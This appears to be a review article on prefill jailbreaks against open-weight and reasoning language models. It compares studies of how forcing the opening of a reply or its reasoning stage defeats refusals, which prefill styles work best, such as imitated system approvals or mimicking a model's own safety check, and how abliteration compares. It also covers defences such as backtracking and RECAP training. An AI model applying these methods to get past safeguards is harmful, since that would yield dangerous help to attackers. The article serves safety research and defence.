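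The header seems to combine evidence that is hard to detect in the reply itself. Other chat-template tokens also worked far better than an ordinary token such as a line break. A likely reason is that safety training mostly teaches a model to decide immediately after this markup whether to refuse.

A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Inserting the header and letting the model continue is a stronger test, because it changes what the model does. On most of the well-aligned models in the study, this brought back refusals more than 95% of the time, even deep into a harmful reply. However, ordinary prediction could explain this result without any hidden judgement that the prefill had overruled, because the new header puts the model back at a position where refusals are common, now with a harmful passage in its context.

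*J-Anchor* tracked a refusal signal and a harmfulness signal at each token of the prefill. It used the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a hidden state affects the model's later output and expresses the result as scores for words. The refusal signal was based on words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and the harmfulness signal on words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". Each signal's zero point was its average on harmless text.

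Both signals weakened over the prefill, but the refusal signal weakened faster. By the end, it had fallen to the level of harmless text, while the harmfulness signal was still above that level and remained detectable as the model wrote its answer. *J-Anchor* calls this pattern "refusal-state erosion". It is consistent with the poor probe results at the last written token, because a signal can be higher on average for harmful replies and still be too noisy to classify each one.

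These measurements are correlational. A prefill that makes the word "sorry" less likely will also lower a signal built from words like "sorry", whether or not the weaker signal causes the compliance. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the reply changes.

### Pushing the model back towards refusal

Many of these experiments use a refusal direction. A hidden state is a list of numbers, so it is also a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers average the hidden states *h* over requests that the model refuses and over requests that it answers, and subtract one average from the other:

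$$r = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{refused}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{answered}]$$

Adding *r* to the hidden states makes a refusal more likely, and removing the part of each state that lies along *r* makes it less likely. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) showed that removing this part could make models answer harmful requests they otherwise refused. Editing a model's weights to remove the direction permanently is called abliteration.

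A prefill may work by pushing the hidden states away from this direction, in which case pushing them back should restore the refusal. Kwon tried this with a related direction, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding it to the hidden states of the prefill and the reply raised the refusal rate from at most 7% to 48%. Adding a random direction of the same size raised it to 14%, so some of the effect came simply from disturbing the model.

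In another version of the experiment, Kwon replaced the entire hidden state at the start of the reply with an average state from harmful requests, and the model refused every time. It also refused every time in the control, which used an average state from harmless requests. Breaking the model's connection to the prefill was therefore enough to cause refusal, whether or not the new state carried information about harm.

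A more specific intervention worked better. Kwon averaged the model's hidden states while it was refusing and while it was complying under attack, then added the difference between the two averages to new attacked replies. The refusal rate rose from about 0% to 74% on requests not used in the calculation, while a random change of the same size had no effect. Changing only the first half of an 18-token window was enough. In the earlier experiment, which added the harm direction, changing only the first position restored 9% of refusals and changing the second half restored 6%. The prefill's influence therefore depends on several early tokens, not just the first.

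*J-Anchor* made a similar comparison on four models. It moved the refusal signal back towards the level it had at the assistant header, before the attacker's text began, and repeated the procedure with random directions. The attack success rates are for the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, with the same short prefill each time.

| Model | No change | Random directions | Refusal directions |
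|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% | 49.5% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% | 45.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.7% | 34.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 82.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

On the Llama and Qwen models, restoring the refusal signal had a much larger effect than a random disturbance, which is causal evidence that the signal matters. On Gemma-4, random directions worked just as well, so the result is weak evidence about the role of refusal in that model. Attack success rates don't separate refusals from garbled replies, because both count as failed attacks.

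Even where these interventions work, they don't show that a single direction controls refusal. Kwon found that the best single direction was less accurate at predicting whether a model would refuse than a probe that used the whole hidden state. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that refusal involves more than one direction. They also caution that adding or removing a direction tests whether it is relevant to refusal, but doesn't establish that the model normally uses it to refuse.

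Even without a prefill, a model may fail to refuse if the prompt requires its reply to start with something else. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The model often refused when the questions were open-ended, but almost never when they were multiple-choice and it had to answer with a letter. The probability of a refusal token grew gradually from about layer 11 on open-ended questions, but stayed near zero on multiple-choice questions, where the model settled on a letter between layers 15 and 18.

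When questions that the model usually refused in open-ended form were made multiple-choice, its hidden states were about as far from the refusal direction as they were for harmless prompts. To test whether choosing a letter was suppressing the refusal, Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the choice of letter. The probability of a refusal token rose from under 1% to about 5%, while disabling random heads had little effect. The correct letter still had a probability of about 64%, so these heads explain only part of the effect. The result was also weaker on Qwen3-8B.

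### When models turn back

Models sometimes refuse even after a compliant opening. In some of the Llama-2 replies that Vega and colleagues examined, the model refused straight away. In one, it began to answer, then immediately declined. In another, it gave a nearly complete harmful answer and discouraged the activity only in its final sentence.

A prefill's effect is easier to reverse when the opening commits the model to less. When Kwon added the harm direction at a fixed strength, the model returned to refusing 86% of the time after a one-word agreement, but only 6% to 12% of the time after a long opening that promised detailed instructions. The request's harmfulness may also matter when the opening leaves the model room to refuse. With the noncommittal opening, refused requests tended to have higher harm scores than answered ones. In random pairs of one refused and one answered request,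 the refused request had the higher score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer. With the stronger prefill, nearly every request succeeded, so there was little variation to predict.

*J-Anchor* reports that the refusal signal recovered more strongly during attacks that failed. This is consistent with the signal causing the refusal, but the signal would also rise if the model were about to write "sorry" for some other reason.

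Developers can train models to abandon unsafe replies partway through more often, though the models sometimes misjudge when to do so. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) trained Llama-3-8B to write a special reset marker when its reply became unsafe and then start again. The paper's examples include a correct reset, a reset of a reply that was already safe, and an unsafe reply that the model continued without resetting.

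## Success rates on open-weight models

Early success rates depended heavily on who or what judged the replies. Vega and colleagues attacked the chat version of Llama-2-7B with 485 harmful requests. A base model, which had no safety training, wrote a prefill for each request after seeing 15 examples. Without the attack, the automatic judge Llama Guard classified none of the replies as harmful, and a researcher who read them classified 0.4% as harmful. The attack raised Llama Guard's figure to 66.2% and the researcher's to 90.9%.

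The two judges disagreed about many more replies than this gap suggests. According to the error rates Vega and colleagues report, the researcher labelled about 441 of the attacked replies harmful and 44 safe. Llama Guard flagged 66% of the harmful ones and 68% of the safe ones, so its verdict on a reply was almost useless for predicting the researcher's. Vega and colleagues still consider Llama Guard useful for comparing attacks. Both judges did rank the unfinished sentence above the plain agreement, by a factor of 3.3 according to Llama Guard and 2.5 according to the researcher.

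The hand-labelled figure is also open to question, because one person did the labelling and counted vague answers as successes. Qi and colleagues used a stricter standard and reported a success rate of no more than 57.0% for the same model. They also used different requests and prefills, so the two studies don't contradict each other, but no single number measures how vulnerable Llama-2 is.

### The same words in the prompt and in the reply

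A comparison within one study avoids this problem because the judge stays the same. When Wang and colleagues moved a passage from the end of the user's message to the start of the reply, the attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 2% to 69%. On AdvBench, a larger set of about 500 harmful requests, it rose from 1% to 58%.

To write the passages, Wang and colleagues asked a model how it would begin a helpful reply to a harmless request, such as one about playing basketball. They then inserted the subject of the harmful request into those openings. Only the markers between the turns separated the passage's two positions, so its distance from the model's first new token can't explain much of the difference. In every layer except the first, the model gave the passage much more attention when it was part of the reply. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that attention caused the compliance.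 Kwon's experiment also supports that explanation, because blocking attention to the prefill sharply reduced harmful content.

In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, testing 32 open-weight models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, on about 22,000 prompts from five collections. For each request, another model wrote text that imitated the start of a reasoning model's thoughts. Li and colleagues put this text either at the end of the prompt or at the start of the reply. A classifier then judged each result nine times, and they used the majority verdict.

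Text at the end of the prompt raised the success rate by 2.8 to 5.0 percentage points, while text at the start of the reply raised it by 34.6 to 41.4 points. The effect of position clearly isn't specific to Llama-3. The most extreme case was Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, whose rate went from 0.6% to 96.5%. Many of the prompts already contained other jailbreaks, so the averages measure what a prefill adds to a mixture of plain and disguised requests.

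### A test with 115 prefills per request

These studies tried only a few prefills on each request, but an attacker who runs the model can keep trying. Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested 50 models from six developers with 23 kinds of prefill, most of them new, and five variants of each. Their main test set was ClearHarm, a set of 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

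An abliterated model, which has been modified to remove its refusals, wrote the prefills for 20 of the 23 kinds. It received the request, one example and an instruction to write that kind of opening. Simple programs produced the other three kinds by scrambling or disguising the letters of an ordinary statement of agreement. None of the prefills imitated a particular model's usual style of reply, so the main results apply to an attacker who uses the same prefills on every model.

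Two models built to classify harmful content, GPT-OSS-Safeguard and Qwen3Guard, judged the replies. They were given the request and the model's continuation but not the prefill, so harmful words in the prefill couldn't count towards success. A reply counted as a success if GPT-OSS-Safeguard gave it at least 4 out of 5, a score meant for strong, actionable guidance, and Qwen3Guard agreed.

Struppek and colleagues calculated a baseline without prefills for both of their measures, ASR_any (all 115 prefills) and ASR_best (the most successful kind of prefill). The ASR_any baseline is the share of requests that the model answers at least once in 115 attempts. For the ASR_best baseline, they divided those attempts into 23 groups of five and used the group with the highest success rate.

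### Results on large recent models

The table shows results on the 179 ClearHarm requests for the six large models that Struppek and colleagues examined most closely. The GPT-OSS-120B figures are for an attack that also supplied an empty reasoning stage. This model was much harder to attack when the prefill went into its reasoning.

| Model | No prefill, best group of 5 | No prefill, any of 115 | Best kind of prefill (ASR_best) | Any of 115 prefills (ASR_any) |
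|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 (0528 version) | 53.6% | 83.2% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 16.2% | 73.7% | 96.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.5% | 29.6% | 90.5% | 100.0% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 8.9% | 91.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 7.3% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 0.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |

On five of the six models, a single kind of prefill worked for between 74% and 96% of the requests, and trying every kind worked for nearly all of them. (Struppek and colleagues report a rate above 90% for the best kind on Qwen3-Next Instruct in their text, but 87.2% in their detailed results.) The vulnerability extends beyond questions about weapons. On StrongREJECT, a broader set of 313 requests that includes fraud, disinformation and hate, ASR_any was between 90% and 97% for the same five models and 79.6% for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

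DeepSeek-R1 has one of the highest success rates under attack, but it also answered 83.2% of the requests at least once without a prefill. The baseline was even higher for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which answered 93.3% in 115 attempts without a prefill and 98.3% with prefills. A prefill therefore adds little for an attacker willing to make that many attempts on this model. With only five attempts, the best kind of prefill made a larger difference, raising the rate from 67.0% to 93.3%.

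By contrast, the largest version of Qwen3-2507 Instruct, with 235 billion parameters, gave a harmful reply to only one of the 179 requests in 115 ordinary attempts at each. With prefills, it gave harmful replies to 96.6% of them. The shallow-alignment account predicts this pattern.

Qwen3-Next Thinking looks like the exception, but the extent depends on how success is judged. The best kind of prefill succeeded for 87.7% of the requests when GPT-OSS-Safeguard was the only judge, and for 97.2% when Qwen3Guard was. The rate dropped to 32.4% when both had to classify the same reply as a success. That requirement made almost no difference for Qwen3-Next Instruct, where the corresponding rates were 88.8%, 99.4% and 87.2%.

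A likely reason is that the Thinking model often writes harmful material in its reasoning and then refuses in its final answer, and the judges may score such mixed replies differently. Struppek and colleagues describe the stricter figure as a conservative lower bound. A prefill written specially for the model raised even that figure to 54.8%.

Li and colleagues also rank Qwen3-Next among the three safest families, along with GPT-OSS and Gemma-3, and GPT-OSS-20B as the safest individual model. Yet Struppek and colleagues reached an ASR_any of 99.4% on GPT-OSS-20B with an empty reasoning stage. Li and colleagues used a milder and a stronger version of a single template, so a low score in their ranking means that a model resists that kind of text. It does not reliably predict how the model responds when the attacker can vary the prefill.

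### Larger models aren't generally safer

Model size made little difference to ASR_any in most of the families that Struppek and colleagues tested at several sizes. The Llama-3 chat models range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and with a prefill their rates were all between 96.6% and 98.3%. Without one, the largest model refused more reliably than the smallest, answering 67.0% of the requests at least once in 115 attempts, compared with 88.8%.

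In the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family, larger models were easier to attack. ASR_any was 69.8% for the model with 4 billion parameters, 77.7% for 30 billion and 84.4% for 235 billion. Struppek and colleagues suggest that architecture may be responsible, because the larger models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. But the Instruct models, which have the same sizes and designs but different training, had higher rates of 85.5%, 96.6% and 96.6%, so architecture can't be the main explanation for the Thinking models' lower rates.

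Vega and colleagues earlier found Llama-2-13B harder to attack than Llama-2-7B, but they compared only those two models and relied on one unreliable judge. Li and colleagues, who tested 32 models, also conclude that reasoning ability and training matter more than size. DeepSeek made its distilled models by training smaller existing models on R1's output, and Li and colleagues found them consistently less safe than the originals, apparently because the further training had undone some of the earlier safety training.

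### Some kinds of prefill work much better than others

One of the least effective prefills was also the most obvious, a generic agreement to help. Averaged over the six models in the table, it succeeded for 19.6% of requests, while an agreement that named the topic of the request succeeded for 47.1%. The most effective kind imitated a system-level message that approved of helping, and it averaged 73.7%. An invented scholarly reference on the topic (67.5%) and an opening that announced instructions (67.3%) came close.

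The pattern fits the idea that a prefill narrows the range of replies a model might give. A generic agreement can precede almost anything, including an offer of safer information, whereas an opening that names the topic and introduces instructions is harder to continue naturally without giving them. But naming the topic isn't enough by itself, since prefills that attributed a harmless purpose to the request also mentioned its subject and were among the three least effective kinds.

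Prefills that disrupted the text, for instance by reversing words or breaking them up with punctuation, also did badly. Such tricks in a prompt can get a forbidden word past a filter, but a model would not normally start a reply with garbled text. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis suggest that models may "reject" prefills that differ too much from their usual style, which would explain why the same prefill can succeed on one model and fail on another.

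Their experiments show how sensitive the results can be to wording. They tested three small models on the first 100 requests in AdvBench, using three versions of a prefilled agreement that differed mainly in punctuation and layout. On Qwen3-8B, the standard version worked for 61% of the requests and another version for 98%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best single version worked for about three-quarters of the requests, and trying all three worked for 90%. On Gemma-7B, trying all three worked for only 22%.

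Ordinary refusal rates didn't predict this order. All three models refused over 93% of the requests without an attack, and Qwen3-8B, the easiest to attack with a prefill, seemed to refuse most often. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis read the replies and found that Gemma-7B was the most likely to switch from the attacker's prefilled agreement to a refusal, sometimes without a coherent transition, and Qwen3-8B was the least likely. Gemma-7B therefore seems to have recovered more often, which makes a prefill less useful, though nobody has shown what in its training caused this.

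Also, none of the three models naturally started its replies with the standard agreement, even when the request was harmless. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis therefore recommend testing defences against a range of prefills, because a defence that stops only the best-known one could look much stronger than it is.

### Is it worth optimising a prefill?

In sockpuppetting, an algorithm chooses the prefill. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis adapted the search that Zou and colleagues use to find strings for the user's message, so that it looked for a string to start the reply instead. They ran the search on 25 requests at once, aiming to find one string that would work for any request.

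The search was most successful when it built the string one token at a time, up to ten tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting string worked for 71% of 100 new requests, compared with 7% for a string from the basic search placed in the user's slot. When the search optimised all the tokens together, the string worked for only 3 requests on the same model.

The two searches differed not only in where they put the string but also in their targets, the agreeable text that the string was meant to make likely. This result therefore doesn't by itself show that the start of the reply is the best place for an attack. An accidental run with the wrong target showed how much the target mattered. When a gradual search in the user's slot had the same target, it matched or nearly matched sockpuppetting on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7B. Sockpuppetting kept a clear lead only on Qwen3-8B.

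This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' result, which concerned a readable statement of agreement. A search can find a string that, when placed in the user's message, makes the model write the agreement itself, so it matters less whether the attacker's text is in the user's message or the model's reply.

For most attackers, searching for an optimised prefill isn't worth the computing time. Hand-written prefills had higher success rates on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and the optimised string did better only on Gemma-7B, at 31% against 22%. The whole experiment with hand-written prefills, including judging, took the equivalent of about 7 hours on one A100, a graphics processor for AI work, while finding strings by the gradual method took about 119 hours. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis conclude that defenders should worry more about a few quick, hand-written prefills than about optimised ones.

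They also caution that their version of Zou and colleagues' attack did poorly compared with published results, which vary from 23.7% to 88% for Llama-2-7B alone. The size of the advantage over that attack is therefore uncertain.

### Prefilling compared with abliteration

Anyone who can download a model can also permanently remove its refusals by abliteration, or download an already altered copy. Struppek and colleagues used ready-made abliterated copies of three models and gave each copy every ClearHarm request five times, without a prefill. For each request, they paired the reply their judges rated most helpful, preferring longer replies, with the best reply from a successful prefill attack on the original model. GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model, compared the pairs for clarity, completeness and depth.

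| Model | Abliterated copy, 5 attempts | Best kind of prefill, 5 attempts | All prefills, 115 attempts | Preferred replies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.3% | 90.5% | 100.0% | Prefilled, in 86.9% of cases |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 91.6% | 87.2% | 97.2% | Abliterated, in 85.8% of cases |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 78.2% | 32.4% | 75.4% | Abliterated, in 92.2% of cases |

Struppek and colleagues describe prefilling and abliteration as about equally successful, which is true if the attacker can use all 115 prefills. With the same number of attempts, abliteration succeeded more often on all three models, and by a wide margin on Qwen3-Next Thinking.

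Neither prefilling nor abliteration consistently produced better replies. Prefilled replies from GPT-OSS-120B were usually better than those from its abliterated copy, but for both Qwen3-Next models the abliterated copies usually gave more useful replies. Prefills written specially for Qwen3-Next Thinking raised the share of comparisons that the prefilled reply won to 28.5%. Comparing only the best replies favours the side with more replies to choose from, which was probably the prefill attack. This may explain part of prefilling's advantage on GPT-OSS-120B, and it makes the Qwen3-Next results more convincing because abliteration won despite the likely bias.

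Struppek and colleagues call this comparison preliminary. It also depends on which abliterated copies they chose, because some methods of removing refusals damage a model's general abilities more than others. A prefill attack uses the original model with its weights unchanged.

### How reliable are the figures?

All of Struppek and colleagues' success rates come from automated judges. The researchers checked some replies by hand and found a few errors in both directions, which didn't seem to affect the general pattern. But even rare errors can add up over many attempts. If the judges wrongly counted 1% of replies as harmful, and these errors were independent, an attack that never worked would appear to succeed for about 5% of requests after five attempts and about 69% after 115. Such errors would therefore inflate ASR_best less than ASR_any.

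In the baseline, which used no prefill, the judges found a success on only one request across more than 20,000 replies from Qwen3-Next Thinking. They therefore very rarely mistook its ordinary refusals for harmful answers. Replies to prefill attacks are harder to judge because they may be vague or mix harmful material with a refusal. The judges' disagreement about this model suggests that such replies were common.

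Dotsinski and Eustratiadis had to replace their judge for a similar reason. Their first judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tended to label a reply as a refusal if the model warned about the harm and then complied. This error makes an attack look weaker than it is, and it resembles the one Vega and colleagues had found in Llama Guard more than two years earlier.

Nobody in these studies systematically checked whether the harmful answers were correct. Struppek and colleagues didn't try because it would require sensitive expertise. They expect most of the answers to be right, since the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions. Vega and colleagues were less confident about the older models they tested. Some of the replies will be wrong, so an attacker who lacks the expertise to choose between them may benefit less from 115 attempts than ASR_any implies.

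Most of the requests Struppek and colleagues tested were also fairly simple. They asked for general information and needed little reasoning, unlike the detailed technical problems that come up partway through a project. The researchers expect prefills to work on harder requests too, but they didn't test this. The results are strong evidence that prefills can bypass refusals on open-weight models, but much weaker evidence of how much the answers would help someone cause harm.

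Struppek and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and there is less evidence about later ones. In *J-Anchor*'s tests, a single short prefill succeeded for more than three-quarters of requests on both Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, so the resistance that Dotsinski and Eustratiadis saw in the first Gemma isn't a reliable trait of the family. Both models are small, and many larger ones now reason before they answer, which gives an attacker a second place to put a prefill. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (2026) studies this kind of attack.

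## Prefilling models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model first works through the problem in a reasoning stage, which can run to thousands of tokens, and then writes its final answer. Special markers show where the reasoning begins and ends, but the model produces both parts the same way, one token at a time. An attacker can therefore force a prefix at the start of either the reasoning or the final answer.

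Write *z* for the reasoning and *y* for the final answer. The probability of the whole output is

$$P_M(z, y \mid x) = P_M(z \mid x) \times P_M(y \mid x, z)$$

A prefill in the reasoning fixes only the first tokens of *z*. The model still writes the rest of its reasoning, where it may conclude that it should refuse, and it still chooses the first token of its answer, where refusals often begin. A prefill in the answer fixes that token too, but because the reasoning comes before the answer, the attacker also has to decide what the reasoning contains. Leaving it empty removes any safety check the model would have made while reasoning.

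### Prefills in the reasoning and in the answer

Struppek and colleagues tested both positions on several models. The table gives the share of the 179 ClearHarm requests for which at least one of 115 attempts succeeded.

| Model | Normal reasoning, no prefill | Prefill in the reasoning | Reasoning skipped, no prefill | Reasoning skipped, prefill in the answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.6% | 25.1% | 29.6% | 100.0% |
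| Qwen3-32B | 65.9% | 97.8% | 8.9% | 96.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (0528 version) | 83.2% | 99.4% | 14.0% | 93.9% |

GPT-OSS-120B mostly resisted prefills in its reasoning. It usually explained briefly why the request wasn't allowed, then refused. The 20-billion-parameter version resisted about as well, with a rate of 25.7%. Both models stopped resisting when the reasoning stage was empty and the prefill was in the answer.

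Even without a prefill, GPT-OSS-120B answered 53 requests when its reasoning was skipped, up from 1, so it seems to do much of its safety checking while it reasons. Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1 instead gave far fewer harmful replies when they didn't reason. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, which also counts harmful text in the reasoning as a successful attack. Still, reasoning clearly doesn't make every model safer.

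How resistant GPT-OSS-120B appears also depends on the judge. For prefills in its reasoning, the attack success rate was 25.1% when both judges had to agree, but would have been 40.2% with GPT-OSS-Safeguard alone and 84.4% with Qwen3Guard alone.

It is hard to stop some newer models from reasoning. Qwen3-2507 and Qwen3-Next usually reasoned even when given a marker meant to end the reasoning stage early. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey of ways to save computing time, describes the same behaviour on ordinary tasks.

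*Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* tested prefills in the reasoning and in the answer, separately and together, on three recent models: Gemini 3 Flash Preview, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Another model wrote a malicious plan for each of 100 harmful requests, and the researchers inserted it as the target model's own reasoning. The plan alone succeeded about 0% of the time. When they also started the answer with an agreement, the success rate rose as high as 99%, depending on the model. The plan alone probably failed because the model still generated the first token of its answer, and it began with a refusal.

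Struppek and colleagues found instead that prefills in the reasoning worked on most models, but the two studies scored different text. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* ended each plan with a sentence meant to discourage further reasoning and judged only what the model wrote afterwards, which was mostly the final answer. Struppek and colleagues also counted harmful text that the model wrote while reasoning.

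### Harmful reasoning followed by a refusal

That decision matters because successful attacks on DeepSeek-R1, the Qwen3 models, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking usually produced almost all of the harmful material in the reasoning, and the model often refused in its final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these outputs as successes because the material was well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or code.

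For open-weight models, the success rate should include harmful content in the reasoning, because whoever runs the model can read the entire output even if it ends in a refusal. But if a service shows users only the final answer, they never see the reasoning, and a success rate that includes it would overstate the risk.

The judges also disagreed over such mixed outputs from Qwen3-14B, as they had with Qwen3-Next Thinking. When the prefill was in Qwen3-14B's reasoning, the most effective kind of prefill succeeded for 91.1% of requests according to GPT-OSS-Safeguard and 98.3% according to Qwen3Guard, but only 55.3% when both had to agree on the same reply. The judges disagreed much less when the reasoning was skipped and the prefill was in the answer, so that a refusal could no longer follow harmful reasoning. The three rates were then 90.5%, 100% and 89.4%.

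### Imitating a model's own safety reasoning

Struppek and colleagues also wrote prefills tailored to the two most resistant models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next Thinking. These prefills imitated how each model assesses whether a request is safe. The researchers based the GPT-OSS version on the model's replies to borderline requests outside the test set and did little to refine the wording.

On GPT-OSS-120B, this raised the success rate to 92.2%, about the same as the best general prefill achieved with an empty reasoning stage. The harmful replies were also longer, averaging 2,912 tokens compared with 1,754. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, ending the reasoning soon after the imitation raised the success rate from 54.8% to 83.8%.

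So GPT-OSS-120B resisted prefills in its reasoning partly because they didn't look like its own text. Its safety check still influences the answer, but the model can't reliably distinguish a check it wrote from one that someone else prefilled.

### What skipping the reasoning costs

An attacker who skips the reasoning stage may get a less capable model. Struppek and colleagues tested this by prefilling replies to harmless problems. GPT-OSS-120B normally solved 96.2% of the problems in the MATH-500 mathematics test. With an empty reasoning stage, almost every kind of prefill reduced its score, by 10 to 54 percentage points. The imitation system message, the most effective prefill in the attacks, lowered it by 17.4 points, and the invented scholarly reference lowered it by 37.7.

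All of these runs skipped the reasoning, so the differences between them must come mainly from the prefills. The figures therefore reflect both the lost reasoning and the bad start to the answer. The prefill that imitated the model's own safety reasoning lowered performance by only 4.8 points, presumably because the model could go on to reason about the problem.

Both Qwen3-Next models lost little or no accuracy on MATH-500 with most prefills, and some prefills slightly improved their scores. The larger losses came mostly from prefills that disrupted the text, which were also poor attacks. The Thinking version kept its reasoning stage in these tests, and the Instruct version has no separate reasoning stage.

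Scores fall most in mathematics because each step depends on earlier results. A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, and written reasoning lets it store intermediate results and use them later. A factual question often doesn't require this, because the model can recall the answer from its training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-OSS-120B lost an average of 14.8 points from a baseline of 70.3%. This smaller drop fits the explanation, although the questions are multiple-choice, so guessing limits how far the score can fall.

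Struppek and colleagues conclude that many harmful requests rely on factual knowledge and so don't need the ability a model loses when it skips reasoning. The loss would matter more to someone with a difficult technical problem, though repeated attempts may make up for some of it. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* describes work in which models that skipped reasoning did about as well as usual when only one of several attempts had to be right. That helps an attacker only if they can recognise the right answer.

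### Why reasoning models follow a bad start

In principle, a reasoning stage gives the model time to notice a bad start. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that models could accurately identify unhelpful thoughts when asked about them, but struggled to recover when the same thoughts appeared in their own reasoning. In its jailbreak experiments, the smallest model in each of three families resisted harmful injected thoughts best. Among the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models, the larger ones were also easier to attack.

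According to *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), the hidden state at the first token of the reasoning already strongly indicates whether the model will refuse, and passages that look like deliberation have little influence on the outcome. If so, this is another form of shallow alignment, in which refusal is decided at the start of the reasoning instead of the start of the answer. But an early decision can't fully explain refusals in GPT-OSS-120B, which became much less safe when it couldn't reason.

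Models may also get little practice at recovering from unsafe reasoning. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) examined four reasoning models and found that their reasoning rarely became unsafe, but that they tended not to recover when it did.

In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much the start of a model's reasoning affects what follows. They took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five distilled DeepSeek models and had other models continue from there. On the 313 StrongREJECT requests, the share of final answers that GPT-4o judged safe fell from 72.2% to 35.1% for the 32-billion-parameter distilled model, and from 95.2% to 76.7% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which comes from a different family.

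Prefilling a model with the start of a safer model's reasoning usually raised its safety score. The smallest model's score rose from 14.0% to 51.1% with reasoning from the 32-billion-parameter model. But the same kind of prefill lowered Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score to 84.4%, because its own reasoning was safer.

### Training on flawed openings

Peng and colleagues based a training method called RECAP on this weakness. During reinforcement learning, they start some of the model's reasoning with a flawed passage from another model. The passage contains a plan to comply if the request is harmful, and leans towards refusing if it is harmless. The model writes the rest, and the reward depends only on the final answer, so the model has to abandon the passage's approach to score well.

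For each request, the model writes a group of outputs. If output *i* earns a reward *Rᵢ*, its advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely. Suppose four outputs continue the same harmful opening. Three follow it and receive a reward of 0, while the fourth switches to a refusal and receives 1. The refusal has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58, so the model learns to recover from the opening. The calculation leaves out the opening's tokens, so the model doesn't learn to write such openings.

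RECAP thus supplies the harmful openings that, as Young's theorem implies, are too rare in ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the model much.

Peng and colleagues trained two distilled DeepSeek models on 5,000 prompts, of which 1,000 were harmful, 1,000 tested over-refusal and 3,000 were mathematics problems. For comparison, they trained copies with DAPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, on the same prompts but without the flawed openings. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were safe on StrongREJECT.

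| Test | Llama-8B, DAPO | Llama-8B, RECAP | Qwen-14B, DAPO | Qwen-14B, RECAP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No prefill | 96.8% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Flawed opening | 79.2% | 98.7% | 80.5% | 98.1% |
| All reasoning replaced | 70.3% | 98.1% | 73.5% | 96.5% |

Without a prefill, RECAP and DAPO perform nearly the same. They differ when the model is prefilled with flawed openings, which in the test came from a different model than those used in training. RECAP also reduced over-refusal without lowering mathematics scores. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the Llama-8B model's helpfulness score was 91.9% after RECAP and 78.0% after DAPO.

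Further tests on the Llama-8B model suggest that the flaws in the openings are essential. Training with safe openings worked worse than training without openings, probably because the model could earn its reward just by continuing them. Using a flawed opening for every harmful request also worked worse than using one for half of them, because the model never practiced starting safely by itself.

Peng and colleagues attribute the improvement to more frequent self-reflection. This can't fully explain the last row of the table, where the attacker's text replaced the whole reasoning stage, so the model couldn't reflect there. The RECAP models must also have learned to refuse in the answer despite the reasoning before it. But in all three tests, the model chose how to begin that answer, so the results don't show whether RECAP would withstand flawed reasoning combined with a prefilled answer, the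 combination that worked best in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*.

A later method trains a model to recover from its own mistakes. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that another model's flawed reasoning covers only a small part of what can go wrong. As the model trains, a separate safety classifier reads its reasoning. When the reasoning becomes unsafe, the software cuts it off, stores the unsafe beginning, and later has the model try to recover from it. As the model changes, new mistakes replace the oldest ones in the store.

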